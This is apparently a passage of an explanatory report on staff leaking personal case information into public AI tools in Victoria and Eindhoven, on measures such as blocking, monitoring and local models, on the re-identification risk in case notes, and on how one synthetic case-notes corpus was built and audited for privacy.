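In October 2023 the department told all staff not to enter personal or case information into public AI tools. In the same guidance, it told them to weigh the risks and benefits themselves, which the regulator thought weakened the message. The regulator found that the department had seriously breached two privacy principles, one on the accuracy of personal information and one on its security.

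The regulator's compliance notice of September 2024 required the department to:

- tell child protection staff not to use outside AI text tools for their work
- block 15 named tools, including ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini
- scan regularly for similar new tools, so that it could block those too
- prevent the same staff from using Microsoft 365 Copilot
- report four times on how well these measures worked.

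The department accepted the notice. The Parliament of Victoria's *Child protection* (2024) records that in October 2024 Georgie Crozier, a member of the state parliament, questioned the Minister for Children about the ban. The blocks had to stay in place until 5 November 2026, though the department could apply to change them earlier if it had strong evidence for other safeguards. The notice sets no requirements after that date.

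### Files uploaded in Eindhoven

A similar leak came to light in the Dutch city of Eindhoven in late 2025. The city's news page, Gemeente Eindhoven, lists it as a data leak involving public AI. Lintermans's *Privacy and LLMs*, drawing partly on a letter to the city council, reports that the city examined the 30 days from 23 September to 23 October 2025 and found that staff had uploaded many files with personal data to public AI websites. They included youth-care records, internal reports and CVs, mostly from social services. Lintermans does not say how many files were uploaded.

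The city reported the leak to the Dutch data protection authority on the last day of that period. It blocked public AI sites, tightened its monitoring and limited staff to Copilot within its own secured environment. It also asked OpenAI to delete the files. The city could not work out how much staff had uploaded before the 30 days, and it did not individually notify the people affected. In Victoria, the department had been able to tell the family because it knew which report was involved.

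Eindhoven had already been under intensified supervision by the data protection authority since March 2023, and data leaks were one of the five subjects the authority was tracking, according to its letter *Reactie voortgangsrapportage geïntensiveerd toezicht* (Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens, 2024). A law firm's note on the case in *AI in the Workplace* (Westhoeve, 2026) attributes the uploads to ignorance and convenience, not malice.

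In both places, the organisation's formal controls covered only its own systems, and data could still leave through the browser. Like the plain-text log in the benefits office, text that an employee copies into the browser carries no label.

### Blocking, monitoring and a usable alternative

Blocking is the only measure the two organisations adopted that physically stops data before it leaves. It covers only listed sites on devices the organisation manages. An employee can still use a personal phone, and the Victorian order exempts AI features built into common search engines. Both blocks came after the leaks, so these cases show the risk of having no block but not how well one works.

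Training applies on any device, but it depends on people remembering and following the rule. The technology news site Computable reported that the Dutch authority had already warned that employees often use chatbots on their own initiative and against their employer's rules. In one case, an employee of a telecoms company had entered a file containing customers' addresses into a chatbot. In Victoria, about 500 people attended each of two lunchtime sessions on AI, but these dealt mostly with phishing and other outside threats.

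Monitoring can reveal a problem that nobody has reported, as it did in Eindhoven, but its value depends on what it records. The Victorian logs didn't contain the data that staff entered, so they couldn't show whether a visit involved a client. Eindhoven's analysis identified the kinds of file that staff had uploaded, but only after the files had gone. Neither therefore meets both conditions for coverage.

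None of these measures removes the reason people use the tools. The Victorian worker wanted to save time and turn short notes into polished paragraphs. Lintermans argues that people find ways around a complete ban and that employers should offer a safe tool and clear rules. His company sells AI training, so he has an interest in that conclusion, but the scale of unapproved use supports it. Uniserver's *Helft van de Gemeentemedewerkers Gebruikt AI op eigen Initiatief* (2025), a survey of IT decision-makers in Dutch municipalities, reports that 55% of officials use AI on their own initiative. Uniserver sells private cloud services, and the figure comes from IT decision-makers rather than the employees.

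An approved tool needs checking too. Eindhoven made Copilot its permitted alternative, while the Victorian regulator ordered the department to prevent child protection staff from using it. A privacy assessment for the Dutch government had found risks in Copilot, and in early 2025 the municipalities' information security service, IBD (2025), advised municipalities on how to limit them. ITdaily's *Amsterdam halts Copilot due to ‘high privacy risks’* reports that Amsterdam paused a Copilot trial because of the assessment, and attributes the risks to Microsoft's lack of openness about how it processes personal data.

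An agency can avoid sending files to a provider by running a model on its own computers. Moon, Tamura and colleagues did this in *The Promises and Perils of using LLMs for Effective Public Services* (2026), running Meta's Llama 3.1 on notes from a large Canadian child welfare agency. The agency worried that some families stayed in its care system longer than necessary. The model helped find notes that showed progress towards a family's agreed goals, but it missed developments that called for a social worker's judgement, which were the cases where workers most wanted help.

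Running the model locally would have kept the Victorian family's details inside the department, but it would not have prevented the mistake about the doll. The department accepted that even a secure, approved AI tool can produce errors that staff fail to catch. The best-supported arrangement for child protection is therefore to block public tools, offer a local one for limited tasks such as finding relevant notes, and leave risk assessments to people.

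### Why removing names is not enough

The Victorian worker claimed to have removed names before using ChatGPT. Even if that were true, the text might still have been personal information. Under the state's privacy law, information is personal if someone can reasonably work out whom it concerns, and the Office of the Victorian Information Commissioner notes that the remaining details can identify someone when combined with other sources.

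Case notes are especially revealing because they record a sequence of events. Suppose an agency has N clients and somebody knows k dated events in one client's life. If a share p of clients match each event, and the events are independent, the expected number of other clients who match them all is

(N − 1) × pᵏ.

If an agency has 1,682 clients and each event in a person's file, such as "received an eviction notice in spring," fits one client in ten, then about 1.7 other clients on average will match any three of the events and about 0.17 will match any four. A record that matches four events therefore probably belongs to that person. This calculation assumes that events are independent, but real ones are not, since an eviction often leads to a stay in a shelter, so identifying someone may take more than four. A file covering several years, however, can contain dozens of events.

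A neighbour, landlord or former partner may know four such events without any special access. Once they find the right record, they can read everything else in it, such as a diagnosis or the area where the client now lives. Replacing exact dates with seasons makes each event less distinctive but keeps the order of events. Five different events can occur in 120 orders, some of which will be rare.

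### A case-notes corpus with stated boundaries

Researchers need realistic notes to test tools for social workers, but this kind of re-identification makes real notes hard to share. In *Synthetic Longitudinal Case Notes for Human Services*, Lin, Nelson and colleagues (2026) used 63,142 real notes on 1,682 clients of a US housing agency to create 3,137 notes about 87 invented clients. This team, separate from the one behind AgentRaft, defined in advance which data could go to an outside model and which could go to other researchers.

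The work ran in five steps:

1. Software on the team's own machines removed names and other identifiers from the real notes.
2. A local language model turned each note into a structured list of facts, such as the client's problems, the services offered and the outcome.
3. A program measured how often these facts occurred, how they combined and how they changed from one note to the next.
4. The program used these statistics to generate histories for invented clients.
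5. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 wrote the invented histories up as notes, imitating the style of some redacted real ones.

| Data | Where it may go | Protection |
|---|---|---|
| Unredacted notes, client identifiers and facts from real cases | Nowhere outside the local system | Only local models process them |
| Statistics from real cases | Nowhere directly, but they shape the invented histories | No formal limit on what they reveal about one client |
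| Invented facts | GPT-5.2 | They describe no real client |
| 146 redacted real notes, used as style examples | GPT-5.2, in rotation | Automatic redaction and a manual check |
| Finished notes and their invented facts | Researchers with approval for a noncommercial project | Copying audit and membership test |

The style examples are the only real text sent to an outside company. The redaction software tends to miss identifiers, so the team checked all 146 examples by hand and found no remaining identifiers. The examples can still contain sensitive facts about health, immigration or legal trouble, and the sequence problem applies to any that describe several events. The 146 examples cover only the released corpus, and a separate writing experiment sent redacted examples to another OpenAI model.

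The boundary makes the invented histories less realistic. They came close to only 4.3% of real clients with several notes, while a same-sized sample of real clients came close to 18.6%. A program trained on the invented notes to identify a client's main need still scored 83% as well on real notes as one trained on real notes. All eight social workers who reviewed samples supported using them to train staff, but none supported clinical use with real clients.

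### The copying audit and the membership test

The copying audit compared each note with the style examples GPT-5.2 was given when writing it. The longest shared passage was eight tokens. The team also checked every ten-token sequence in the corpus against all the real notes. Only 13 of 210,039 matched, and all 13 were stock phrases. This is good evidence that the corpus does not repeat real notes word for word, but a note that retells a client's history in new words could pass both checks.

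The membership test asked whether an outsider could tell which real notes had served as style examples. If the examples had left a trace, they should resemble the finished notes more closely than other real notes do. The test measures this with a score called AUC, which here is

AUC = P(a random style example is closer to the corpus than a random other real note).

A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing. Lin and colleagues got 0.475 when they compared facts and 0.535 when they compared text. They had decided that any score above 0.55 would need further investigation.

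The second result offers limited reassurance because the test used only 127 style examples. If the notes are independent, the standard error is about √(1 ÷ (12 × 127)) ≈ 0.026, giving a 95% range of roughly 0.485 to 0.585. The test therefore found no leak but can't rule out one above the team's own threshold. The average score could also miss a single exposed client. If one example were always the closest match and the rest behaved randomly, the score would rise by only about 0.004.

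The test also looks only for traces of the style examples, not of the much larger set of cases whose statistical patterns were used to invent the histories. A client with a very unusual history could have influenced those patterns without being among the examples. A further check found that invented histories singled out a real client less often than other real histories did, which makes an obvious leak of this kind less likely.

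Lin and colleagues state that none of this amounts to differential privacy, a formal limit on how much any one person's data can affect what is released. Let M be the whole process that produces the corpus, and let D and D′ be two sets of case notes that differ only in one client's records. The process has differential privacy at level ε if

P(M(D) ∈ S) ≤ e^ε × P(M(D′) ∈ S) for every such pair and every set S of possible results.

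If ε is 0, the client's records have no effect on the probabilities, which is noninterference for that client. A small positive ε allows a limited effect. Auditing one finished corpus cannot establish this limit, because it applies to every corpus the process might have produced and to attacks nobody has tried. The team would have to add carefully measured randomness when it learned the statistics, and either protect the style examples in the same way or omit them. That would probably make the notes less realistic, and Lin and colleagues cite earlier work in which text produced under such a guarantee performed poorly for critical subgroups.
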